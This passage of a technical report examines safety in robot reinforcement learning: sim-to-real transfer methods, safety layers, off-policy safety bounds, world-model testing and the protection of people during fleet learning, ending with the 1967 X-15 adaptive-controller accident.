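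A policy trained in simulation can have most of its falls and collisions there, before it reaches the physical robot. Wendl and colleagues' race car, for example, started with a cautious policy from a simulator. But the safety of such a policy carries over only as far as the simulator is accurate, and nobody can measure that accuracy without data from the physical robot.

### Where the gap comes from

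The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the physical robot. *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020) describes earlier work on a four-legged robot that traced part of the gap to how the motors respond and how late the sensor readings arrive. If a simulator leaves out 50 milliseconds of delay, a warehouse robot driving at 1.5 m/s will be 7.5 cm past the position its policy is responding to.

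Contact and friction are harder to simulate because they depend on surfaces that vary from place to place. On Liu and colleagues' air-hockey table, uneven airflow made the puck drift more on the right side than on the left.

A policy can be less safe in a second simulator than in the one it trained in. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) moved a drone policy from its training simulator to a more detailed one. Over 100 flights, the average deepest incursion into an obstacle grew from 0.1 to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. The paper suggests training with enlarged obstacles to compensate. The physical drone had no incursions, but it flew only a tenth of the test cases. If that means ten flights, the true share of flights with an incursion could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

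Small errors also add up, because each step starts where the last one ended. A bound used by Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, shows how quickly this can happen:

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \le J_c^{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step, $\varepsilon_0$ is the simulator's error about where episodes start, and $\varepsilon_T$ is its average error in the probabilities of what happens next. If the starting states are right, $c_{\max}$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then with an $\varepsilon_T$ of 0.001 the real cost could exceed the simulated cost by as much as 9.9. That is a worst case, since most errors don't lead to harm, but it is far more than a budget of 1.

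Training can make matters worse by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives a five-state example in which the shortest simulated path to the goal passes through a state the real robot can't recover from, so the best policy in simulation fails completely in reality. Similarly, if a warehouse simulator gave the wheels too much grip, the robot would learn to take corners too fast.

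### Calibrating and randomising the simulator

*System identification* reduces the error by measuring the physical robot. Engineers put the robot through a set of movements, record how it responds, and adjust the simulator's masses, frictions and delays until the same commands produce the same movements in both. They then train the policy in the corrected simulator.

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that simulators implement physics differently, so corrected values fitted to one may not suit another. Even the method that performs best in a more faithful simulator may not perform best on hardware, according to *Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance Observers* (2026).

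A simulator's calibration also goes out of date as the robot wears. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026) recalibrates the simulator from real runs when the robot detects an anomaly, because a fault missing from the model can invalidate a guarantee based on a fixed model. This could detect the warehouse robot's worn wheels, but only after they had started to affect its driving.

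Engineers often don't know the right values for a simulation. In *domain randomisation*, they choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as the friction of the floor, and draw many simulated worlds from those ranges. The algorithm trains the policy in all of them, maximising its average reward while keeping its average cost within budget. A policy that works across the whole range of simulated worlds will probably work in the real world if the real values lie within the chosen ranges. Some theoretical work, including *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022), assumes that they do.

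Even then, a robot can meet its budget on average and still be unsafe on some floors. Suppose the warehouse robot trains on ten simulated floors. It touches no shelves on nine of them but averages 8 contacts per episode on the tenth, which is slippery. Its average across all ten is 0.8, within a budget of 1. If the customer's floor is like the tenth, the robot will average eight times its budget.

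### SPiDR: training with a simulator known to be wrong

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, adds a charge for the simulator's possible error. It starts from a bound on real cost:

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W(\hat{p}_\xi, p^*)\big]$$

Each $\xi$ is one simulated world. $D_W$ is the distance between that world's predictions of the next state, $\hat{p}_\xi$, and what really happens, $p^*$. $L_C$ limits how fast future cost can change between nearby states. If training keeps the whole right-hand side within budget, the policy also stays within budget on the physical robot.

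Unfortunately, $L_C$ and $D_W$ are unknown, and As and colleagues acknowledge that estimating them requires real data. SPiDR instead measures how much the simulated worlds disagree. At each training step, it runs the same action from the same state in several worlds and calculates the variance $v$ of the resulting states. It then trains with the cost

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a)$$

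Suppose four simulated worlds predict how far the warehouse robot will travel in the next step. On a flat aisle the predictions are 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00 m, with a variance of 0.00005. On a ramp they are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 m, with a variance of 0.05. If $\lambda$ is 10, the ramp adds 0.5 to the cost of the step and the aisle adds only 0.0005. The robot learns to avoid the ramp, or to cross it in a way that makes the predictions agree.

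As and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1, with ten. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. The car also performed better with SPiDR, because the less cautious policies often overshot the target. The Go1 completed every trial with SPiDR without falling. With an earlier method for handling model error, used at its default settings, the robot followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

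These are good results for policies that had never run on a physical robot, but the penalty depends on the simulated worlds giving different predictions where they are wrong. If none of them includes a wet floor, they may all predict the same short braking distance, and the robot is not penalized for relying on it. The safety theorem deals with this by assuming that the mismatch is bounded and that $\lambda$ is large enough to cover it. In one test between simulators, SPiDR stayed within budget even though its training simulator left out effects present in the other, so it can tolerate some omissions. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess had to tune SPiDR's penalty separately for each environment.

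*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Lavaei, 2026) formally measures the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, so that a controller can treat that gap as a bounded disturbance. The gap between the detailed simulator and the physical robot still has to be measured separately.

### Air hockey: learning the rest on the real robot

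Fine-tuning continues the learning on the physical robot, where trials can again do damage, so the robot needs protection while it practises. In Liu and colleagues' air-hockey work, ATACOM, the safety layer that Magliano and colleagues later modified, provides that protection.

Engineers write each constraint as $k(s) \le 0$. If a mallet must stay between $-1$ and 1 on a line, then $k(s) = s^2 - 1$. ATACOM adds a *slack variable* $\mu$, which measures the room left before the limit, so that $k(s) + \mu = 0$ in every permitted state. Those states now form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. Robohub's account compares it to a sphere: a point that always moves tangentially to a sphere stays on its surface. ATACOM calculates the command as

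$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^{\dagger}\,\psi \;-\; \lambda J_u^{\dagger}\,c \;+\; B_u\,a$$

where $u_s$ moves the robot and $u_\mu$ changes the slack. The term $B_u a$ turns the learner's action $a$ into movement along the surface. The term with $\psi$ cancels any drift away from the surface, and the term with $c = k(s) + \mu$ pulls the robot back after small errors. ($J_u^{\dagger}$ converts those corrections into commands.)

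For a mallet whose velocity the robot controls directly, the simplest choice of $B_u$ gives a velocity of $(1 - s^2)\,a$. An action of 1 moves the mallet at full speed in the middle, at 19% of full speed at $s = 0.9$, and at 2% at $s = 0.99$. Even random actions therefore move the mallet slowly near the edge. The real arm had 21 such constraints: 14 on its joints, five that kept the mallet on the table and inside its boundary, and two that kept other parts of the arm from hitting the table.

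The paper reports an 87% success rate in simulation, one percentage point higher than Liu's slides, and confirms the fall to 12% on the physical robot. Scoring requires a precise strike, and small errors in simulating the arm and puck were enough to prevent one. A conventional planning program scored on 30% of its shots, so the learned policy was clearly worse at this point.

The robot then had to correct its *value function*, a learned estimate of future reward that still reflected the simulator. It played 100 episodes with its policy fixed and retrained the value function on them before it resumed learning. Even so, it performed worse after 500 episodes than at the start. By the end of training it had recovered and reached 71%, measured over only 100 test shots, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points. A customer whose robot learned this way would have to tolerate the early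 drop in performance.

The simulator's errors ruined the scoring, but the largest constraint violation in these tests stayed close to zero, probably because the constraints concerned the arm's own position, which engineers can model well, while scoring also depended on the puck. Violations can't be exactly zero, because the controller issues commands in steps and the arm doesn't follow them perfectly. In simulation, with the correct speed limit for the arm, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation. Overstating the arm's top speed generally led to more violations than understating it, because ATACOM then issued commands that the arm couldn't carry out.

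The method protects less well against things the robot doesn't control. In a simple simulation, a robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles that moved along fixed paths and could go as fast as the robot. It arrived in time without a collision in 90% of episodes when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, in 64% when it estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and in 34% when it assumed the obstacles were standing still. People in a warehouse also move, so they are much more like these obstacles than like the edge of an air-hockey table.

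Engineers also have to specify the constraints. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the robot learn a constraint instead, but the same action then produces different movements as the constraint changes. This made training fail until the researchers modified the algorithm.

ATACOM stays active on the physical robot. *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) instead applies a barrier filter during training and removes it afterwards. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs without a filter. This saves computation on the robot but makes safety depend on the learned behaviour transferring correctly, since no filter remains to correct errors.

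### A bound that does not depend on the simulator

Real data can also guide the choice of policy before a risky trial. *SafeAPT* (2022) trains a varied collection of policies in simulation and predicts the safety and reward of each. After every real trial, it updates these predictions and uses them to choose the next policy. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* adds a shielded practice stage between simulation and deployment, then calculates a lower bound on performance in new environments.

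Dejavu, the method of Tangri and Calliess, estimates a new policy's real cost before that policy has moved the robot at all. The robot keeps running a policy $\pi$ that is already within budget, while a candidate $\tilde{\pi}$ trains in simulation. The algorithm then reweights the costs the robot recorded, according to how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the same actions:

$$\hat{C} = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde{\pi}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}\right) c_t$$

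Suppose the warehouse robot passes people quickly in 10% of encounters and slowly in the rest. It records a near miss in 4% of the quick passes and 1% of the slow ones, or 1.3% overall. The candidate would pass quickly half the time. Its near-miss rate can be estimated from these records, without the simulator, by counting each quick pass 5 times and each slow pass 0.56 times, which gives 2.5%.

Dejavu adds a margin for statistical uncertainty and lets the candidate take over only if the result is within budget. It can repeat the check as data arrive, without weakening the guarantee. It also divides a fixed allowance for mistakes, $\alpha$, among all future tests, so that over any number of updates

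$$\Pr\big[\text{some deployed policy exceeds the cost limit}\big] \le \alpha_0 + \alpha$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the chance that the original policy was unsafe. In the experiments the two added up to 10%. A poor simulator can't break this guarantee, but it makes progress slower by proposing candidates that fail or only just pass. If a candidate's margin below the limit is half as large, proving that it is safe can take four times as much data.

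The current policy still has to explore by occasionally passing people quickly, because otherwise its records would contain no evidence about quick passes. The candidate also has to stay fairly close to the current policy, because the weights multiply. Three quick passes in a row would count 125 times, and a few such sequences could dominate the estimate. Dejavu caps the weights, but if the cap ever takes effect, the estimated cost may be too low. The proof assumes that the cap never takes effect, that episodes are independent, and that the world doesn't change.

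Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, 20 times each, using a deliberately optimistic simulator for training and a second simulator to stand in for reality. Dejavu stayed within its guaranteed failure rate and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Constrained policy optimisation earned the most reward but frequently exceeded the cost limit.

On two of the tasks, Dejavu was allowed 10 million steps in the stand-in for reality. At 50 steps a second, that would take one robot about 56 hours, but the fleet of 1,000 would need less than four minutes. Such a method therefore suits a fleet, although the robots' floors, loads and wear would have to be similar enough to pool their data. No one has yet tested Dejavu on a physical robot.

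### World models as safety tests

Most simulators calculate motion from equations that engineers wrote, but a *world model* learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built one by fine-tuning the video generator Veo 2 on robot data. The model uses the robot's planned movements and the current images from its four cameras to generate the images those cameras would show next. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds.

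The team compared its model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The model ranked the policies accurately in familiar scenes. The team also tested scenes with a different background, added small or large distracting objects, or a new object for the robot to handle. Across these changes, the best policy's predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though over only a handful of conditions. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so the model is better for comparing policies than for certifying a success rate.

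The team edited hazards into the images to look for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it when told to close the laptop. They then recreated both scenes with props, and the physical robot behaved as predicted. This is a very useful way to find dangerous behaviour without risking injury to a person.

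The paper reports a correlation for task success, but not how often the model failed to predict unsafe actions on the real robot. The model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and it had trouble with contact, where many injuries would begin, especially when the objects were small. People also had to score the videos by hand. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that a world model with accurate predictions can still lead to unsafe decisions because of errors elsewhere, such as in its memory or in how it scores outcomes.

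For the warehouse fleet, a world model could generate thousands of scenes in which somebody steps out from behind a rack, and engineers could reject any policy that hit the person. It is harder to predict how workers will respond to a robot that passes them faster than before. Some may step back, and others may get used to it and stop looking. If the training videos show only slow robots, the model has to extrapolate, and the engineers won't know how accurate its predictions are until real robots drive faster near real people.

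## How do robot fleets learn in the field today, and what protects people meanwhile?

Only real robots can show how workers respond when a robot starts driving faster, and a fleet collects that evidence much sooner than a single robot. Fleet learning is a loop in which the robots run each updated policy and collect the data for the next one.

Google ran early versions of this loop. QT-Opt (2018) pooled grasping attempts from several robots, MT-Opt (2021) extended the approach to many tasks, and a project published in 2023 used a fleet of mobile robots to sort waste in office buildings. Wang and colleagues note that QT-Opt and MT-Opt mostly learned short tasks, largely from scratch. Current fleets start from a VLA that already does the job fairly well, so their trials are probably much less erratic.

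### Learning with a supervisor at the controls

Much of the current work builds on HIL-SERL, the single-robot method from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A person watches the robot practise and takes over by remote control when it gets stuck or heads into danger. The robot trains on both its own attempts and the person's corrections.

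The supervisor therefore both teaches the robot and guards it and its surroundings. Most takeovers seem to be for teaching. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed when HIL-SERL needs a person on tasks such as inserting a plug. The arm may hover around one spot, move away from its target because its estimates of which actions will succeed are wrong, or jam against the target. Only one situation they list, an obstacle in the arm's path, mainly concerns collisions, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of danger.

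They then replaced the supervisor with rules based on a single recorded demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the recorded path, the program steers it back. If the arm gets stuck near the target, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the recording. After eight minutes of training, the robot inserted a plug in 50 out of 50 tests, compared with 0 out of 50 for a similar method without interventions. On five of six tasks, the method reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL did with a human.

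These rules can replace the human teacher, but not the safeguards that protect people. They avoid obstacles only because the person who recorded the path kept clear of them, so they don't protect a hand that appears later. In tests with a fixed starting position, the program also switches off all the rules once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

Researchers usually treat human help as something to minimize. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm. It scores both methods by how often the robot succeeds alone, how much help it needs and how efficiently it works. A robot could do well on all three measures and still pass dangerously close to someone.

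### Practice in batches

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies human corrections and reinforcement learning to a large VLA at the company Physical Intelligence. In each round of its RECAP method, the robot attempts a task many times, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert watches some attempts and corrects mistakes. A second model, the value function, learns from these records to predict how many steps remain until success.

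RECAP uses the value function to grade actions. Suppose the function predicts 600 steps remaining before a movement and 500 after it, and the movement took 50 steps. The robot is then 50 steps ahead of the prediction, and the movement gets a good grade if that gain exceeds the threshold for the task. The policy trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, with their grades. At work, it receives an instruction to produce good actions.

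The reward subtracts one point for every step and a large amount for a failed attempt. It penalizes some kinds of damage, since spilling the coffee makes an espresso attempt a failure. But a movement that narrowly misses someone's hand gets no extra penalty if the attempt succeeds, and a faster movement scores higher.

RECAP also labels every human correction as good. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. If an operator hurriedly swung the arm past a coworker, the policy would learn to copy that movement.

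Working in rounds leaves time to test a policy before anyone uses it. Each round retrains the policy from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version, which the researchers found helped prevent drift. Robots trained this way made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

### New policies within a minute

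*SOP* (2026) describes a system that removes most of the delay between rounds. Ten two-armed robots made by AgiBot restocked groceries, folded laundry and assembled boxes using one shared policy. People took over when a robot was about to fail, and a cloud server continuously trained the policy on the results. Robots typically fetched each new version within seconds or tens of seconds. After three hours, success rates on the three kinds of task were between 94% and 98%.

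Makers have reason to want their robots to learn in use, because practice can improve them quickly. Four robots reached 80% success on grocery restocking in 72 minutes, while one robot needed 174 minutes. In another test, three hours of live practice raised a policy's success rate from 57% to 80%, while adding 80 hours of human demonstrations to its training raised it only from 58% to 61%.

The robots switch to a new policy only between episodes. *SOP* gives data quality as the reason, since a switch mid-episode would corrupt the recording. The rule also spares people from working next to a robot that changes its behaviour halfway through a movement.

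Wang and colleagues' *Learning while Deploying*, from May 2026, uses the same infrastructure with a different learning algorithm. Its 16 AgiBot robots worked on eight tasks: four kinds of grocery restocking, plus brewing tea, mixing cocktails, making fruit juice and packing shoes. Over four hours they collected about 60 robot-hours of experience. The server broadcast a new policy every 50 training steps, and half of these transfers took 38 seconds or less, which is too short for a human reviewer to assess a policy.

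The average score rose from 0.76 to 0.95, but learning on the job accounts for only part of this:

| Policy | Average score | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| After reinforcement learning on stored data | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| After live learning on the fleet | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Training on stored data raised the score by 0.12, and live learning across the fleet then added another 0.07. For about 188 hours of the stored data, people deliberately steered robots into failures and unusual situations. Much of what the policy learned about failure therefore came from staged examples.

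Evaluators also scored the long tasks leniently, grading each of the five to eight steps separately and giving half marks for a step that needed one retry. If each step either succeeded or failed, independently and with a 91% chance of success, a robot would complete all the steps in only 62% of attempts at a five-step task and 47% of attempts at an eight-step task.

The learning algorithm does limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. It aims for

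$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy trained on demonstrations, $Q$ is the estimated chance of success (slightly discounted for time) and $\lambda$ controls how strongly $Q$ counts. With $\lambda = 2$, the value in the experiments, the target shifts the odds between an action certain to succeed and one certain to fail by a factor of at most 1.65. Repeated over a long task, such small shifts can still change the outcome a great deal. The limit makes wild behaviour less likely, but it has nothing to do with harm. If the starting policy sometimes reaches across a person's arm and this saves a retry, training makes the reach more common.

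Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not explicitly model execution safety", which is a serious limitation for robots that slice fruit and pour hot water. The policy also outputs 30 movements at a time, which the robot executes at 30 per second, so the robot can act for a full second before the policy receives new observations. A person can walk 1.6 m in that time.

### Ninety-six robots without corrections

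Human corrections take more work as a fleet grows. In Collective Experience Learning, the method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), people teach each task only in an initial phase, through demonstrations and corrections. This phase brought average success on five tasks to 81%. After that, the robots learn only from their own experience.

When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches. The policy then trains on those stretches more often, and never imitates the failed actions. For example, if one robot fumbles a charging adapter while passing it from one gripper to the other, training concentrates on moments when other robots made the same transfer successfully.

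Success rates rose to between 93.3% and 99.2%, depending on the task, in 120 trials per task on two robots that had contributed no training data. With 96 robots, the success rate for packing a phone into its box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. In a comparison with 16 robots, removing the retrieval step lowered the success rate for phone packing from 86.7% to 64.2%.

Larger fleets generally did better, but a small one could make the policy worse. Training with eight robots lowered the success rate below its starting level in phone packing and stool assembly. The researchers suggest that eight robots didn't produce enough varied successes to match the failures.

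The fleet still needed people throughout a run of nearly eight hours. Operators marked each of 9,834 attempts as a success or a failure, reset the scenes and, in the paper's words, "monitored robot safety". The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, so someone had to judge an outcome and prepare a new scene every 2.5 seconds on average. All the robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. Outside that hour, only 65 of the 96 robots were working at any moment on average, probably because many were waiting for a reset.

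A technical fault, such as a lost network connection, full memory or a failed sensor, interrupted some part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average. These faults took up only 1.3% of robot time, because the system restarted each affected robot while the others kept working. At the same rate per robot, the 1,000 warehouse robots would have a fault about every two minutes. An arm at a table can usually just stop when it loses its connection, but a robot driving at 1.5 m/s has to be able to brake without help from the cloud.

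When a robot's software crashes, the cloud may still be calculating a movement, and the scene may have changed by the time the software restarts. To keep the robot from acting on an image from before the crash, the system labels every movement with the process that requested it, and the restarted process discards any requested by the process that crashed.

Fast updates may also matter less than this line of work suggests. With 16 robots, the success rate on phone packing was 75.0% when the robots received a new policy every 100 training steps, 86.7% with a new policy every 500 steps, and 80.0% with one every 1,500. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, given 120 trials each. If a longer interval barely reduces performance, a maker could use the extra time to test each new policy.

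### What stood between the robots and people

None of these four systems learns with a separate cost and budget, as a CMDP would. They train for success, and RECAP also trains for speed. Protection had to come from elsewhere:

| System | Robots | Human protection described | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP, by Amin and colleagues | Two arms, fixed in place | An expert watches some attempts and can take over | Success, completed tasks per hour |
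| *SOP* | 10 with two arms | People take over when failure looks likely | Success, attempts per hour |
| Learning while Deploying, by Wang and colleagues | 16 with two arms | Operators take over when they judge it necessary | Task scores, time per task, data delays |
| Collective Experience Learning, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Up to 96 with two arms | Operators monitor safety and reset scenes | Success, faults, downtime |

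The last column doesn't count injuries, near misses or unintended contacts with people, and the descriptions of these experiments don't include fences or force limits as part of the method. The robots may well have had both, since arms of this kind often come with limits on joint movement and force, but a reader can't tell how much they contributed to safety.

Much of the protection probably came from the choice of task. In Collective Experience Learning, the policy controls only the arms and grippers, so it can't drive the robot's wheeled base into anyone. The work takes place on a tabletop, and people mostly need to come close only to reset the scene. But an operator may have had to reach into a robot's workspace thousands of times in one day, and safety at those moments depends on the arm staying still until the operator has moved away.

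Some of the scoring rules discourage damage. In the stool task, an attempt fails if the robot pokes the table, and in a flower-arranging task it fails if the vase moves by more than 2 cm. Similar rules could cover people, for example by counting any contact with an operator as a failure. But if attempts are labeled only as successes or failures, a dropped cable and a crushed finger count the same. These labels also don't record near misses in successful attempts, and the robots then copy the actions from those attempts.

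Even if nobody had been hurt in the roughly 660 robot-hours of the 96-robot run, the true injury rate could be as high as one per 220 robot-hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the warehouse fleet would cause about 73 injuries a day. The real rate is presumably far lower, but these experiments are too small to show it.

### When robots outnumber supervisors

HIL-SERL needs one person's continuous attention for each robot. A company can't staff 1,000 learning robots that way, and tired supervisors respond less consistently. The teaching may also suffer. In Collective Experience Learning's tests with human corrections alone, larger fleets eventually stopped helping on two tasks and lowered success on the stool task. Collective Experience Learning suggests people's limited capacity to monitor and intervene as one possible explanation, along with changes in the data.

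One person can supervise only a limited number of robots. Suppose an operator watches 20 of the warehouse robots by camera, and each robot needs a two-minute takeover once an hour. The takeovers fill 40 minutes of every hour. If the requests come at random, each robot waits about two minutes on average for its turn. With 30 robots, the takeovers would fill the whole hour, and some robot would nearly always be waiting.

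A delay of a few minutes hardly matters if a robot is stuck in front of a shelf, but it is dangerous if the robot is driving towards someone. If the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and the person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the gap closes by 3.1 m every second. Even a supervisor watching only that robot might react too late.

Robots can also ask for help. *Learning from Fleet Experience* cites an earlier method, ThriftyDAgger, which reserves a limited number of human interventions for situations that look new or risky. This uses people's time well, but it depends on the robot recognising the risk. If the robot fails to detect a person behind a rack, that person's presence won't trigger a request for help.

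Human supervision therefore scales tolerably well for teaching robots but badly for preventing collisions. A large fleet needs shields and protective stops that work without a supervisor, so that people can concentrate on corrections, labels and unusual cases. These automatic protections matter even more when robots learn without human corrections, as in Collective Experience Learning. Because learning then continues without anyone ready at the controls, a company could cut supervisors' jobs to save money without noticing that they also guarded against accidents.

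### One policy on every robot

The best safety argument for fleet learning is that every robot can learn from a rare failure that happens to one of them. An accident too rare for a single warehouse robot ever to experience could still happen somewhere in the fleet every couple of months.

However, today's algorithms may not give such an event enough weight. In Collective Experience Learning, each failure raises the priority of the successful moments that resemble it, and each later failure multiplies existing priorities by 0.88. After 20 more failures, less than 8% of the original boost remains. A fleet that often drops cables would soon stop emphasising the lesson of one serious accident. This design makes sense for improving average success, but for safety, engineers would need to keep rare, severe cases in the training data permanently and weight them by how much harm they did.

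An update can also make robots worse at tasks nobody is checking. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues studied this in simulation in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026). They trained a vision-language-action model to pick up household objects, using between 1 and 144 combinations of object and scene, then tested it on objects it had not trained on. Training on a single combination made the model worse at picking up new objects. With enough variety, the better methods improved performance by up to 39 percentage points on new objects and up to 58 on familiar objects in new scenes.

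Variety alone wasn't enough; the successful methods also used a critic, which in this case predicted reward instead of failure. Retraining on successful attempts, which is closer to what Collective Experience Learning does, carried over much less. The comparison didn't include Collective Experience Learning's retrieval step or physical robots, so it is only weak evidence against that method.

Averages also hid some large declines. The method with the best overall results, which used the critic to update the policy, picked up wine bottles much less often than the original policy did. It succeeded in only 12% of wine-bottle trials, even after training on all 144 combinations. Another method, which left the policy unchanged and had the critic choose among 32 proposed actions, succeeded in 44%. Korniak and colleagues suggest that policy updates can cause forgetting on objects unlike those in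 training. In the warehouse, an update might improve deliveries overall but make the robots worse at passing someone on a ladder if few training recordings included ladders.

When all the robots run the same policy, they all acquire such a weakness at once. Suppose an update raises the collision rate to one per 1,000 robot-hours. A single robot working 16 hours a day would have a collision about every two months on average, but the fleet would have one every hour. Engineers would discover the problem sooner, but only because people were being hit. Makers of driverless cars face the same problem when one software fault leads to the recall of a whole fleet. The maker can reduce the harm by releasing the update to a few robots first.

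Continuous learning makes a faulty policy harder to contain, because robots running it produce the training data for the next one, and different robots may be running different versions at the same time. Collective Experience Learning records which version produced each movement, which would help investigators trace an accident to an update. A maker would also need a way to return every robot to an earlier version quickly and to remove the faulty policy's recordings from the training data.

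Shared computers create a similar risk. Cloud servers sent the 96 robots their movements over a single dedicated link, so a failure of the servers or the link could stop the whole fleet at once. The reported 1.3% of lost time covers faults in individual robots and excludes such failures.

### What companies say about robots at customers' sites

Several companies say that robots at their customers' sites learn or have received learned policies. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, which describe quite different methods. Nomagic's updates are the easiest to supervise, because the company can test each version before sending it out. Physical Intelligence's rounds of practice and retraining also leave time for tests, while AgiBot's reinforcement learning on Longcheer's production line leaves much less. Reimagine Robotics gives some responsibility to its customers' workers,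 who may know the job well but have no training in judging whether a correction is safe for others. People are most obviously exposed in Walden Robotics' case, since its robots share shifts with them. The "continuous" learning it claims could mean learning on each robot, pooling data across sites or sending out frequent updates, and a customer would need to know which it is to decide when to repeat a risk assessment.

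Published evidence on live fleet learning is narrower than these claims. *SOP*, *Learning while Deploying* and Collective Experience Learning all used AgiBot robots, and AgiBot staff took part in the last two. The 96-robot run took place at a single collection site, where staff were there to reset every scene. Korniak's co-authors include people at Nomagic, Physical Intelligence and Amazon, so AgiBot is not the only company interested in improving general-purpose policies after deployment.

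A customer's warehouse would be harder because nobody resets the aisles after each delivery, the people nearby have their own work to do, and the robots' loads and floors differ from site to site. Before agreeing to live learning there, a customer could reasonably ask the maker for the number of contacts and near misses per robot-hour for each policy version.

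## What has gone wrong with robots in the field?

Few counts of contacts and near misses are published, so the public record of robot accidents consists mainly of official investigations, recall filings and bystanders' videos. The best records concern aircraft and driverless cars, which have their own investigators. These records are relevant because both kinds of machine also move near people under software control, and their makers often change that software after deployment.

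For a robot that learns, the cause of an incident matters more than how serious it was. If a controller went wrong by adjusting itself, engineers need to limit the adjustment, but turning off learning would not have prevented the incident if the policy had not changed since the robot shipped.

### A flight controller that adjusted itself

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call it the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

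That system, the MH-96, adjusted its own *gains*, which determine how strongly an aircraft's control surfaces respond to an error. The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, where control surfaces have almost no effect, so no single gain suited the whole flight. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule the MH-96 followed. It filtered its own output for oscillations around 0.5 Hz, where engineers expected instability to appear, and compared their strength with a threshold:

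$$y = |G_f(s)\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set}$$

Here $\delta_{ad}$ is the controller's output, $G_f$ is the filter and $k_{set}$ is the threshold. The gain went down when $y$ was positive and up otherwise. This kept the controller's gains as high as possible without causing oscillations.

This is far simpler than reinforcement learning, but as with learning on the robot, the controller's behaviour changed during use, and nobody could test a new setting before it took effect.

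*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline of the flight. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. It came out of the spin in an upside-down dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation. The control surfaces swung back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. After 17 seconds of this, the aircraft began to break up.

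Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but that the electrical fault started the accident. They think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Adams was also supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control, 92 seconds before the oscillation began, but the evidence indicates that he forgot.

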